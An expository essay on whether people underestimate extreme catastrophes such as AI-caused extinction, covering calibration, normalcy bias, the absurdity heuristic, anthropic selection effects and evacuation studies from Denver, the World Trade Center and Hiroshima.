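# Disbelief in extreme catastrophes: normalcy bias, absurdity reactions and the net bias in judgments of AI risk

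## What it means to underestimate a catastrophe

Psychologists have studied how people judge the probability of disasters for more than half a century, and they have found errors in both directions. People may treat a flood or a fire as less likely than the signs warrant, and they may also judge an event more likely simply because it would be terrible. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Others find the idea far-fetched. Each side can attribute the other's probability estimates to fear or complacency. Whether people on the whole put the probability of such a catastrophe too low or too high is an open question.

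### Credence and calibration

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, whether or not they state it. Philosophers place it on a scale from 0 to 1 and distinguish it from belief, which is all or nothing. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Elizabeth Jackson gives the example of believing both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but with a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second. Disbelief also covers a range of credences, so someone who does not believe that AI will wipe out humanity may put the probability at one in a million or one in five.

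A *bias* here is a systematic push on a credence from something other than the evidence. *Deflation* leaves the credence below what the person's evidence supports, and *inflation* leaves it above. Credences are judged against the evidence the person had, not against what happened next. An engineer who has good reason to think a bridge is sound, and puts the chance of collapse this year at one in a million, has shown no bias even if the bridge collapses within the year.

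Extreme events are rare, so most accurate credences in them are small, and a low probability is not suspicious just for being low. The usual starting point is the *base rate*, how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If a river has topped its levee in two of the last hundred years, 2% is a sensible first estimate for next year. Much smaller numbers can also be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes extinction risk very seriously, grants in his 2008 survey *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that a lottery ticket can have a one in a hundred million chance of winning, since otherwise the ticket sellers would go broke. He objects to experts who offer such numbers without actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model.

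*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. People are often poorly calibrated. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Alpert and Raiffa put a total of 1,000 general-knowledge questions to their subjects and asked for ranges that the subjects were 98% sure contained the answer. About 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did, so outcomes to which people had in effect given a 2% chance happened 42.6% of the time. These subjects gave surprises too little probability, but people can also give an event too much. In another study in the same survey, physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, and in the group where their estimates averaged 88%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it.

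A calibration check needs a forecaster's whole record, which the public rarely looks at. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the town. The scientists won their acquittal in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a statistical problem. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

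A simulation shows how judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor a worse forecaster. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a larger part that is pure chance. A "perfect" forecaster announces the knowable part, while an "extremist" always announces that number plus 2.5. Over 10,000 outcomes, the extremist's average error is 2.51, against 0.64 for the perfect forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist does better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. This happens because extreme outcomes usually owe a lot to chance, which an honest forecast cannot include. When the outcome in this setup is 2, the perfect forecaster will have announced about 0.67 on average, but the gap is due to chance rather than underestimation.

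The remedy is to sort cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Evaluators still get this wrong. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two recent studies that scored forecasts only where an extreme event had occurred. Similarly, a list of disasters that experts failed to foresee is weak evidence of deflation unless it also includes the disasters that the same experts thought equally unlikely and that never happened.

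### One force upward, four downward

The *severity effect* is the tendency to judge an outcome more probable because it is worse. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave participants an unambiguous display of the probability of a controllable event. Participants still judged the event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were closer to neutral. Harris and colleagues favour the explanation that people estimate high to be safe, because underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. They deny that badness intrinsically distorts probability judgments, which leaves some doubt about whether severity changes what people believe or only the estimates they give.

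Four forces could push the other way. One is *normalcy bias*, which is underestimating the probability or the disruption of a disaster because one expects things to go on as usual. An everyday example is staying at one's desk when the office fire alarm rings. In *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires* (2009), a review of evacuation research for the US standards agency NIST, Erica Kuligowski reports that people's first inclination is to think nothing bad is happening to them. Frequent false alarms strengthen this tendency, and discounting alarms for that reason can be reasonable. If 49 of every 50 alarms have been false, the alarm alone supports a credence of about 2% that there is a fire. It would be biased to keep the same credence after seeing smoke under the door.

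*Unrealistic optimism* is judging bad events less likely for oneself than for comparable people, without grounds. Newlyweds are the standard example. Baker and Emery (1993), in *When Every Relationship Is Above Average*, surveyed 137 people who had recently applied for a marriage licence in Virginia. Their median estimate of the share of American couples who would divorce was 50%, which was about right, but their median estimate of their own chance was 0%. Any one couple might have had grounds for confidence, though hardly for an estimate of zero, and it is difficult to believe that half the sample did. Psychologists disagree about the wider phenomenon, and Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, contend that statistical artefacts can produce the usual evidence for it. Human extinction would also kill everyone comparable, so nobody can feel safer than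 they are, and only optimism measured against an objective standard could carry over to judgments of extinction risk.

People also disbelieve in events without precedent, taking the worst thing they remember as the worst that can happen. For example, someone whose cellar has flooded knee-deep three times buys a pump that can handle knee-deep water. Robert Kates, whom Yudkowsky quotes, wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience", and that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

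The last force is the dismissal of a claim as science fiction. This is a form of *absurdity reaction*, the rejection of a claim because it sounds ridiculous, before weighing the evidence. The blog post *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, says that monkeys can't turn into humans, and considers the matter closed. With AI, a film often triggers this reaction. A reader sees a warning about machines out of control, thinks of *The Terminator*, and stops reading. But films can also lead people to overestimate the risk. Yudkowsky observes that reporters tend to cite *The Terminator* as though it had happened once and might happen again.

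### Low probability, no alarm, no action

People who complain that the public is not taking a danger seriously may mean that the public assigns it a low probability, feels no alarm, or does nothing about it. Each of these can easily occur without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, a chapter on the philosophy of probability, classes credence among the attitudes that represent the world without implying any particular emotion. A person can therefore think extinction quite likely and be calm about it. Yudkowsky remarks, as a personal observation, that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer diagnosis "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". If this is true, it reveals little about how probable those people think extinction is. People can also be far more alarmed than the probability warrants. Sunstein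 and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that when a possibility is frightening enough, people neglect how improbable it is and overvalue precautions against it.

People's judgments of likelihood can change without changing their decisions. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, found that people judge "1 in 100" more likely than "10 in 1000", although the two are equal. This effect did not carry over to hypothetical decisions about accepting or refusing treatment.

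Inferring people's beliefs from their inaction is even harder. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, which Yudkowsky recounts, smoke seeped under the door of a room where subjects were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three subjects sat together, the smoke was reported in only 38% of cases, and a subject sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. One explanation is that each person left the job to somebody else, in which case they may have thought a fire just as likely as they would have alone. Another is that each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, and so thought a fire less likely. The reporting rates don't distinguish between these explanations. Kuligowski divides the response to a fire into perceiving a cue, interpreting it, deciding and acting. A failure at any of these stages keeps a person from leaving,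 but only interpretation concerns how probable they think the fire is.

### Adding the biases up

*Net bias* is the signed sum of all the influences that inflate or deflate one judgment. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, because multiplying odds never produces a probability above 100%. A probability of 5%, for example, is odds of 1 to 19. The scale also has some empirical support. According to *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, people's distortions of probability fit a straight line well when both the true and judged probabilities are expressed as logarithms of odds.

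As an invented example, suppose a person's evidence supports a 5% chance of some catastrophe, a severity effect doubles the odds, and a deflating force such as an absurdity reaction divides them by five.

| Influences at work | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Severity effect only | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Deflating force only | 1 to 95 | 1.04% |
| Both | 2 to 95 | 2.06% |

In natural logarithms the severity effect contributes +0.69 and the deflating force −1.61. The sum, −0.92, is the net bias.

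This person is subject to both biases. An experimenter testing for a severity effect would correctly find that the person judges disasters more likely because they are severe. Yet the person's credence is less than half of what the evidence supports. If the deflating force divided the odds by 1.5 instead of five, the same person would end up at about 6.6%, an overestimate. The net bias is downward only if the deflating factor is bigger than two, and finding either bias alone does not show whether it is.

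Multiplying the biases together assumes that they act independently. Clelland and Haigh found that the severity of an outcome and the "1 in X" format had independent and cumulative effects on judged probability, but both effects raise it. An absurdity reaction might work differently. Someone who dismisses a claim before considering it may never imagine how bad the outcome would be, in which case its severity would not raise their estimate and offset the dismissal.

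### The missing correct answer

Measuring net bias directly requires a correct answer to compare the judgment with, and causes of death provide one. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things kill and compared the replies with the true figures. Yudkowsky reports that people greatly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. This method is attractive because nobody has to list the biases at work or estimate their sizes, since the gap between the judged figure and the true one already includes their combined effect.

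A person's credence in a catastrophe can sometimes be compared with an estimate of the risk even when the catastrophe is without precedent. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate the annual risk from the number of asteroids and the traces of past impacts.

AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no comparable physical record. Humans have never gone extinct, but anyone alive to check would find that whether the risk ahead is small or large. A single outcome can't test a forecast either. If no catastrophe happens, that is consistent with both a 2% forecast and a 20% forecast, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score them. The remaining standard is the probability that the evidence supports, and informed people disagree about that by large factors. Calling a 1% credence an underestimate assumes that the evidence supports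 more than 1%, which is the point in dispute.

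## The argument over whether sounding absurd is evidence of being false

Many people judge a warning about AI by how it sounds because they have no correct answer to check it against, and human extinction caused by software sounds absurd. A very low credence may be justified if sounding absurd is good evidence that the claim is false, but otherwise it is deflation, a bias toward judging the risk too low.

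### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, accepts that rejecting absurd-sounding claims is useful in daily life, but argues that it fails for predictions about the future. A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut, and this one consists in judging a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble the way things normally go. The argument has four steps:

1. The shortcut works as long as the way things normally go stays the same.
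2. Over periods of about fifty years, it doesn't stay the same.
3. People who applied the shortcut to the future have therefore ruled out much of what then happened.
4. They would have done better to say "I don't know".

Inferring that a claim is false because it sounds absurd usually works. Eggs don't unscramble themselves, so someone who hears that one did can safely assume a mistake or a joke. But Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which this shortcut becomes a bias. One is when somebody knows the underlying laws. Most things fall when let go, so a rising object sounds absurd, but anyone who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should trust the calculation. He also mentions the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years.

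People also go wrong when they let the shortcut override abstract evidence such as statistics. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health. He thinks people show absurdity bias if they reject the studies behind this claim because it seems obvious that medicine cures people, though someone could have better reasons for rejecting them.

The remaining circumstance, from step two, is that the surface pattern changes over the period in question. This circumstance matters most for AI, because the other two apply only when somebody already has a good calculation or good data. It is also the least well supported part of the argument. One reader replied that nobody has studied which features of the world stay stable, and for how long, well enough to support such a strong statement.

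Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that anything can happen. He points out that no twentieth-century event, however absurd it would have sounded in the nineteenth century, violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew about in 1850. Another reader objected that nuclear reactions do violate the law as physicists then understood it, and that the law holds once mass is counted as a form of energy, as in Einstein's equation.

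### Worse than a coin flip?

Yudkowsky states the last step in technical terms, writing that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". *Maximum entropy* means spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow, so someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question would give 50% to each answer.

Testing this requires a way to score forecasts. A common method multiplies the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened, so a higher score is better. Suppose people make ten absurd-sounding predictions and one comes true.

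| Probability given to each prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% (maximum entropy) | 0.00098 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.0091 |
| 0.1% | 0.00099 |
| 0% | 0 |

A sceptic who gives each prediction 1% scores about nine times higher than maximum entropy, which gives each 50%, but only about a quarter as high as someone who says 10%. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made much the same point: giving 1% rather than 10% to the one prediction that comes true divides the score by ten, which outweighs the gain from being slightly more confident about the nine that fail. At 0.1% the sceptic only ties with maximum entropy, and at 0% the score is zero regardless of the other nine predictions.

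Yudkowsky's claim depends on what people mean by "absurd". In a later reply, a reader separated two senses. An absurd claim can be one that lacks surface plausibility, or one whose probability is below something like 1% or 0.1%. The reader thought surface implausibility was at least some evidence against a claim, but agreed that it could never justify such a tiny probability for a prediction about the distant future. This seems right. Someone who knows only that human extinction from AI sounds absurd has a reason to lower their credence in it, but not to one in a million.

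### The predictions nobody remembers

Readers also attacked the third step, the claim about history. One called the absurd things that later happened "a highly self-selected sample". People remember that radio and aircraft once sounded ridiculous because both now exist, but they forget the ridiculous predictions that failed, which may be far more numerous. Another reader quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

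Suppose that people made 1,000 absurd-sounding predictions a century ago and 20 came true. Suppose also that historians list the 40 most important changes of that century, and all 20 are on the list. Someone who had rejected every absurd-sounding prediction would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed half of the most important changes.

Someone who hears a new absurd prediction needs to know how often such predictions come true, which in this example is 2%. A historian who starts from the list of great changes finds that half of them had sounded absurd, and may decide that sounding absurd means nothing. That repeats the mistake of sorting cases by outcome rather than by forecast.

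The example doesn't support the sceptic either. Being right 98% of the time is easy when most of the predictions are silly, and it is little help to someone who wanted warning of the big changes. Thinking each prediction is unlikely also doesn't justify expecting all of them to fail. If 50 independent predictions each have a 2% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

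Even if only 2% of absurd-sounding predictions come true, whether sounding absurd is evidence of being false depends on how often ordinary-sounding predictions do. If 400 out of 1,000 ordinary predictions came true, sounding absurd would cut a prediction's odds of being true by a factor of about 33. If only 25 did, it would hardly matter. The reader who raised the selection objection remembered a list of predictions from 1900 of which "maybe half" were correct or close to it. That is some evidence against Yudkowsky, but one list recalled from memory is a small sample, and somebody chose which predictions to print.

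### Who vouches for an odd claim

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why the shortcut might be less reliable for claims about the future than for other claims. In many fields, society has fairly reliable ways to certify that an odd claim is sound. Quantum mechanics sounds absurd, but universities teach it and engineers build devices that depend on it. People therefore learn to treat a lack of endorsement as a further reason to reject an odd claim. Claims about the future have no comparable system, and Hanson suggested that people don't correct for this.

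Suppose, for illustration, that physicists eventually endorse 90% of the odd physics claims that are true and 1% of those that are false. If an odd claim has gone years without an endorsement, its odds of being true should fall by a factor of about ten, because only 10% of true claims lack one, compared with 99% of false claims. Now suppose that for claims about the year 2080 the figures are 5% and 1%. A missing endorsement should then lower the odds by only about 4%. Someone who applies the physics discount to claims about the future will therefore cut their odds about tenfold, far more than is justified.

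This is a plausible explanation of one influence that lowers estimates of risk, though Hanson suggested it without testing it. The same lack of checks lets bad predictions circulate for decades, so it may be reasonable to give an odd claim about the future a lower starting probability than an odd claim about physics.

### When to stop arguing

If some absurd claims deserve a hearing, people still have to decide which ones. The blogger Scott Alexander faced this problem after he mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader objected because his main argument was that the plan was absurd. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander replies that every argument eventually rests on calling something absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more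 cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they aren't hiding amazing construction technology, which he could defend only by calling the alternative absurd.

Alexander has a workable rule for public argument, which is to stop at the first premise the other side accepts. Readers who already think Neom is ridiculous don't need a cost estimate. But when he was young and looked for rebuttals to a book of studies supporting extrasensory perception, he found only sceptics laughing at it, which didn't help him learn what was wrong with the studies. By the same rule, "that's absurd" is a poor reply to somebody who thinks AI could cause extinction, because they don't accept that the idea is absurd. Alexander counts AI risk among his own beliefs that many people find absurd.

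Deciding what to believe in private is harder, and Alexander offers only what he calls a "mediocre answer" in four parts:

- Make predictions and keep score. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too early.
- Look again when someone you trust tells you that you have dismissed something too fast.
- Now and then, check something thoroughly even though you are sure of it.
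- Ask why the claim came to your attention at all.

Nobody has a reason to think that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, so anyone can dismiss the idea at once. Saudi Arabia's plan to build the city of Neom deserves more thought, because the government says it will spend $500 billion on it. Alexander explains this away by saying that the king is a megalomaniac and that people are afraid to object. He admits that he hates this kind of reasoning, which explains why people hold a belief without showing that it is false.

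Keeping score is the most useful of the four because it can show which way a person errs and by how much. But it works only on claims that resolve within a reasonable time, so for AI extinction a person has to rely on their record with other unusual predictions.

### Rutherford's moonshine

One of the most quoted failures of scepticism came from Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he spoke in Leicester about experiments that broke up atoms by firing protons at them. *The Times*, as quoted in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that this was a very poor way to produce energy, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, called such hopes "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting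 of the Atom* (1933) reported the news under the words "A theory exploded".

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. He later recalled thinking about it as he walked, and having an idea as a traffic light on Southampton Row changed to green. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would become two, then four, and after ten rounds more than a thousand. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke.

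Rutherford had a physical reason for his remark and wasn't just reacting to how the idea sounded. As Europhysics News (2011) points out, the remark is true of a single reaction. Firing a beam of protons at a target takes far more energy than the few successful collisions release. In Alexander's terms, he had gone one level down and stopped at the unstated premise that every reaction needs its own particle from outside. But he also claimed more than his calculation supported. In the version of the speech given by his biographer A. S. Eve, he said of controlling atomic energy for commercial use that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

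Szilard had trouble interesting anyone in the chain reaction. He approached the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, and Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that described the laws of a chain reaction, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He knew what was at stake because in 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. At the time he had taken it as fiction and hadn't asked whether such things could happen. He then needed £2,000 to test the elements one after another, which the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise for him but couldn't.

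Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech. This fits Hanson's account well, because Szilard's idea was sound but for years he could find almost nobody to vouch for it.

It's less clear what Rutherford himself believed. *Advent calendar #23* describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy, and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon it would make possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise reports that he feared the release of this energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the most famous example of expert disbelief doesn't show disbelief, because Rutherford's credence was much higher than his words implied.

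The selection objection applies here too. People quote the moonshine remark because it failed so quickly and so badly. If no element had released the extra neutrons, it would have been a sensible warning that nobody remembered. Rutherford had once been on the other side of such a dispute. *Atomic Transmutation* recounts that in 1907 Lord Kelvin doubted that atoms could change into other atoms, and when a colleague suggested that he read the evidence, he answered that he had read Rutherford's book and "remained unconvinced". Two famous errors aren't enough to estimate how often eminent physicists are wrong when they dismiss something. One would also need to count the ideas that deserved dismissal, and Szilard had one of those as well. His first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, which can't sustain one and had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong.

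### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Forgetting failed predictions makes scepticism look worse than it is. Another kind of selection could lead people to underestimate danger. Nobody can remember the extinction of their own species, so a history without one may be weak evidence of safety. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that people can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday, since it would have prevented their existence.

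Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, warn that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security". They tried to avoid this problem by using the ages of planets instead, and concluded that external events that could destroy the Earth happen at most once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that their derivation contains a fundamental error and that the Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate.

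*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Its example can be restated with 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period, which life has a 10% chance of surviving. About 500 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of them and on the 500 that had none. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. A survivor who took that figure as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

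Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. A survivor knows how many eruptions there were and that life survived them. Over ten periods, a planet with a 50% eruption rate has about a 0.25% chance of surviving, while one with a rate of 1 in 11 has about a 43% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 170. Thomas shows that, over a long record, this cancels the distortion, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

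Thomas imagines a Martian studying the Earth, who would exist whatever the Earth's volcanoes did. The Martian can treat the long survival of life on Earth as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that a human with the same facts should draw the same conclusion. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on how a person's own existence should affect their probabilities, which Thomas concedes is controversial.

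Natural extinction risk can be estimated without settling that dispute. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, base their estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about one in ten. They then check whether the long record could be a selection effect. If the ability to study the past arises by chance, observers who survived a high extinction rate would usually have acquired it early and would see a short history behind them. In their simplest model, selection changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The record would be uninformative only if observers almost always need close to 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible.

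Other species provide a check on the bounds, since people can observe their extinctions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the typical species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Their highest estimate for mammals is about one extinction per species every 550,000 years. Known hazards also fit the bounds. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years, and mass extinctions happen about once in 30 million. Giant eruptions happen every 17,000 years by one estimate, which would break the stricter bound of 1 in 87,000 if every such eruption caused an extinction. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, and there is no clear sign that it nearly wiped them out.

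All of this concerns dangers that human ancestors also faced. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite a warning that even against those dangers, modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not. Advanced AI is a new danger, and its clean record is weak evidence of safety because the record is short, which is a simpler reason than observation selection. If a technology carried a 5% chance of causing extinction every year, people would still have an 86% chance of surviving the first three years. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that researchers studying entirely unprecedented developments must often rely mainly on experts' subjective judgments.

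## Field studies of people facing disasters

Floods, fires and hurricanes, unlike human extinction, happen often enough to study. Researchers have interviewed survivors since at least the 1950s, and the idea of normalcy bias comes from that work. By analogy, if people disbelieve a flood warning while the river is rising, they may also disbelieve warnings of an AI catastrophe, which they have never seen.

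### Where the idea comes from

The usual definition of normalcy bias dates from 1994, when two reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health centres, who had helped to coordinate services for victims of the Gulf War, proposed the continuity principle. It holds that helpers should try to preserve victims' routines, relationships and sense of their own history at every stage of a disaster. The officers wrote that two mistakes get in the way of this, normalcy bias and "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well the victims will cope. They were writing about how to treat people, and they used the terms to explain bad decisions rather than to report a measurement.

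On 16 June 1965 a flood struck Denver, and about 3,700 families left their homes. Drabek and Boggs (1968), in *Families in Disaster*, interviewed a random sample of 278 of these families and found that their first response to the warnings was "marked disbelief", whoever the warning came from. Drabek (1986), in *Warning*, a chapter of a book surveying disaster research, concluded more generally that the initial response to a disaster warning is disbelief.

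Because the sample was random, it is good evidence that disbelief was common among the families who left. But they all left, so their disbelief can't have lasted very long. The study can't show how many families disbelieved the warnings and stayed at home, because it didn't include them.

The families also did not express their disbelief as a probability. Calling it a mistake would require knowing how likely they thought a flood was and how often such warnings came true.

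Disaster researchers also use "normalcy bias" for how people explain away the first signs of danger. They take a distant explosion for a truck backfiring, or a trembling house for heavy traffic. They are usually right, since backfiring trucks are much more common than explosions.

### From the warning to the door

*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) divides the response to a warning into six steps: hearing it, understanding it, believing it, applying it to oneself, deciding what to do and doing it. Someone may believe that the river will flood but not that the water will reach their street, which is unrealistic optimism if they have no grounds for it. People can also misunderstand a warning in either direction, because a 50% chance sounds almost certain to some and fairly unlikely to others.

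People rarely go through these steps alone or only once. After the first warning they usually look for confirmation, which researchers call *milling*. *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973) describes milling in Denver, where about half the families first heard of the flood from radio or television, and two-thirds of those were with other family members at the time. They then talked to neighbours face to face and telephoned friends and relatives. Only 9% of households tried to check with officials. In a later study by Drabek, cited by the journalist Amanda Ripley (*How to Get Out Alive*, 2005), most people consulted four or more sources before deciding whether to leave.

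Milling sometimes takes more time than people have, but it isn't evidence of bias. Suppose someone correctly thinks that a flood warning has a 20% chance of being right, and that phoning a cousin upstream would show whether it is. Unless the water is very close, calling is better than either ignoring the warning or running.

After that, people tend to leave or stay depending on what their neighbours do. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, yet 55% of the population stayed despite four days of warning. Dynes and Quarantelli point out that those who stay often build levees, board up houses and carry shop stock to the upper floors. People who do this evidently think something is coming, even if they haven't left.

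### Other people's calm

Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment of 1968 shows how strongly the reactions of others can affect a person. Somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of groups of three. If each member had been as likely to report it as a person alone (75%), and had acted independently, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Subjects who didn't report the smoke told Latané and Darley afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire, and many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. This suggests that having other people in the room made a fire seem less likely to them. They may have made up these explanations to excuse leaving someone else to report the smoke. But subjects were least likely to report it when they sat with two actors who ignored it, and it would be odd to rely on two people who were plainly not going to report it.

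Other people's calm is reasonable evidence of safety when they know more than you do, but it is misleading when they are relying on your calm in the same way. If three uneasy people hide their unease while glancing at one another, each will see two calm faces. These look like two independent opinions that nothing is wrong, although none of the three has formed that opinion.

### The World Trade Center

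On 11 September 2001 thousands of people in New York had to make this judgment with far stronger signs of danger. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center's Tower 1, heard an explosion and felt the building lurch. She told Ripley she had wanted someone to shout back that everything was all right. Instead, a colleague shouted at her to get out. Zedeño picked up her purse, then walked in circles looking for other things to take.

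Many others delayed too. The nearly 900 survivors that the US standards agency NIST interviewed had waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, and some people stayed as long as half an hour. At least 70% of survivors spoke to someone before trying to leave. NIST estimated that about 1,000 people shut down their computers first.

In *Terror Defeated*, Kuligowski (2011) studied the reasons for such delays through a qualitative analysis of transcripts from 245 face-to-face interviews with survivors from both towers. She classified what people had seen and heard, how they had interpreted it, whether they had felt at risk and what they had done next. Some thought nothing was wrong, some recognised an emergency, and others were unsure. Their interpretations depended on the physical signs that reached them and on their training, past experience and role in the office. A sense of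 responsibility for others also shaped what people did before leaving. A manager who checks on the staff, for example, may be slow to leave for that reason alone.

If underestimating the danger caused the delays, people who saw less danger should have left later. Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, brought together several surveys that bear on this, and the results conflict:

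- Sherman and colleagues surveyed 1,139 survivors. Those who at first thought the situation less serious waited longer, but the link was modest, with a standardised coefficient of −0.25, where zero would mean no link.
- Kuligowski and Mileti, with data on 803 survivors, found a direct effect on delay of about zero in both towers.
- Day and colleagues studied 240 survivors. People who had felt at high risk were more likely to leave early, but feeling at low risk didn't predict leaving late.

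The difference may come partly from the questions. Sherman and colleagues asked how serious the situation had seemed at first, while Kuligowski and Mileti asked whether people had believed that *others* were in danger of being killed. Someone on a low floor could have said yes to the second question while feeling safe themselves. The survivors also answered after both towers had collapsed, when it must have been hard to remember how things had looked before.

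Researchers also could not interview the people who died. Ripley reports that at least 135 people died even though they apparently had access to an open stairwell and time to use it. About 15,410 people got out, so roughly 99% of those with a way out escaped. But she adds that if the buildings had been full and people had left at the same pace, more than 14,000 would probably have died.

It is also unclear how many of those who waited were wrong, given what they knew. The complex had survived a bomb in 1993. Many people in Tower 2 were following instructions to stay, and in other skyscraper fires staying inside might have been the right choice. Before the second plane hit, a person in Tower 2 could have thought disaster unlikely without being biased.

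### Hiroshima, 2018

Hiroshima seems at first to offer clearer evidence of bias, because its residents had years of preparation. After a landslide killed 75 people in 2014, the prefecture ran a large disaster education campaign. The share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. When heavy rains came in 2018, only 0.74% of people evacuated, according to *Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021).

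Not knowing where to go can't explain most of the low evacuation rate. But landslides threaten particular slopes and valleys, and people on safe ground had good reason to stay, so the 0.74% figure doesn't measure how many people misjudged the danger. If 3% of the population had been in serious danger, perfect judgment would have produced a figure of about 3%. The gap between 0.74% and 3% would still matter a great deal, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.74% and 100%.

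Ohtake, an economist, accepts that residents may have decided rationally to stay. He also describes ways they could have judged the danger correctly and still made a poor choice. Leaving is certain to mean a trip through the rain, an uncomfortable night and little privacy, while the harm from staying is only possible, and people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Others intend to leave when the advisory comes, then put it off.

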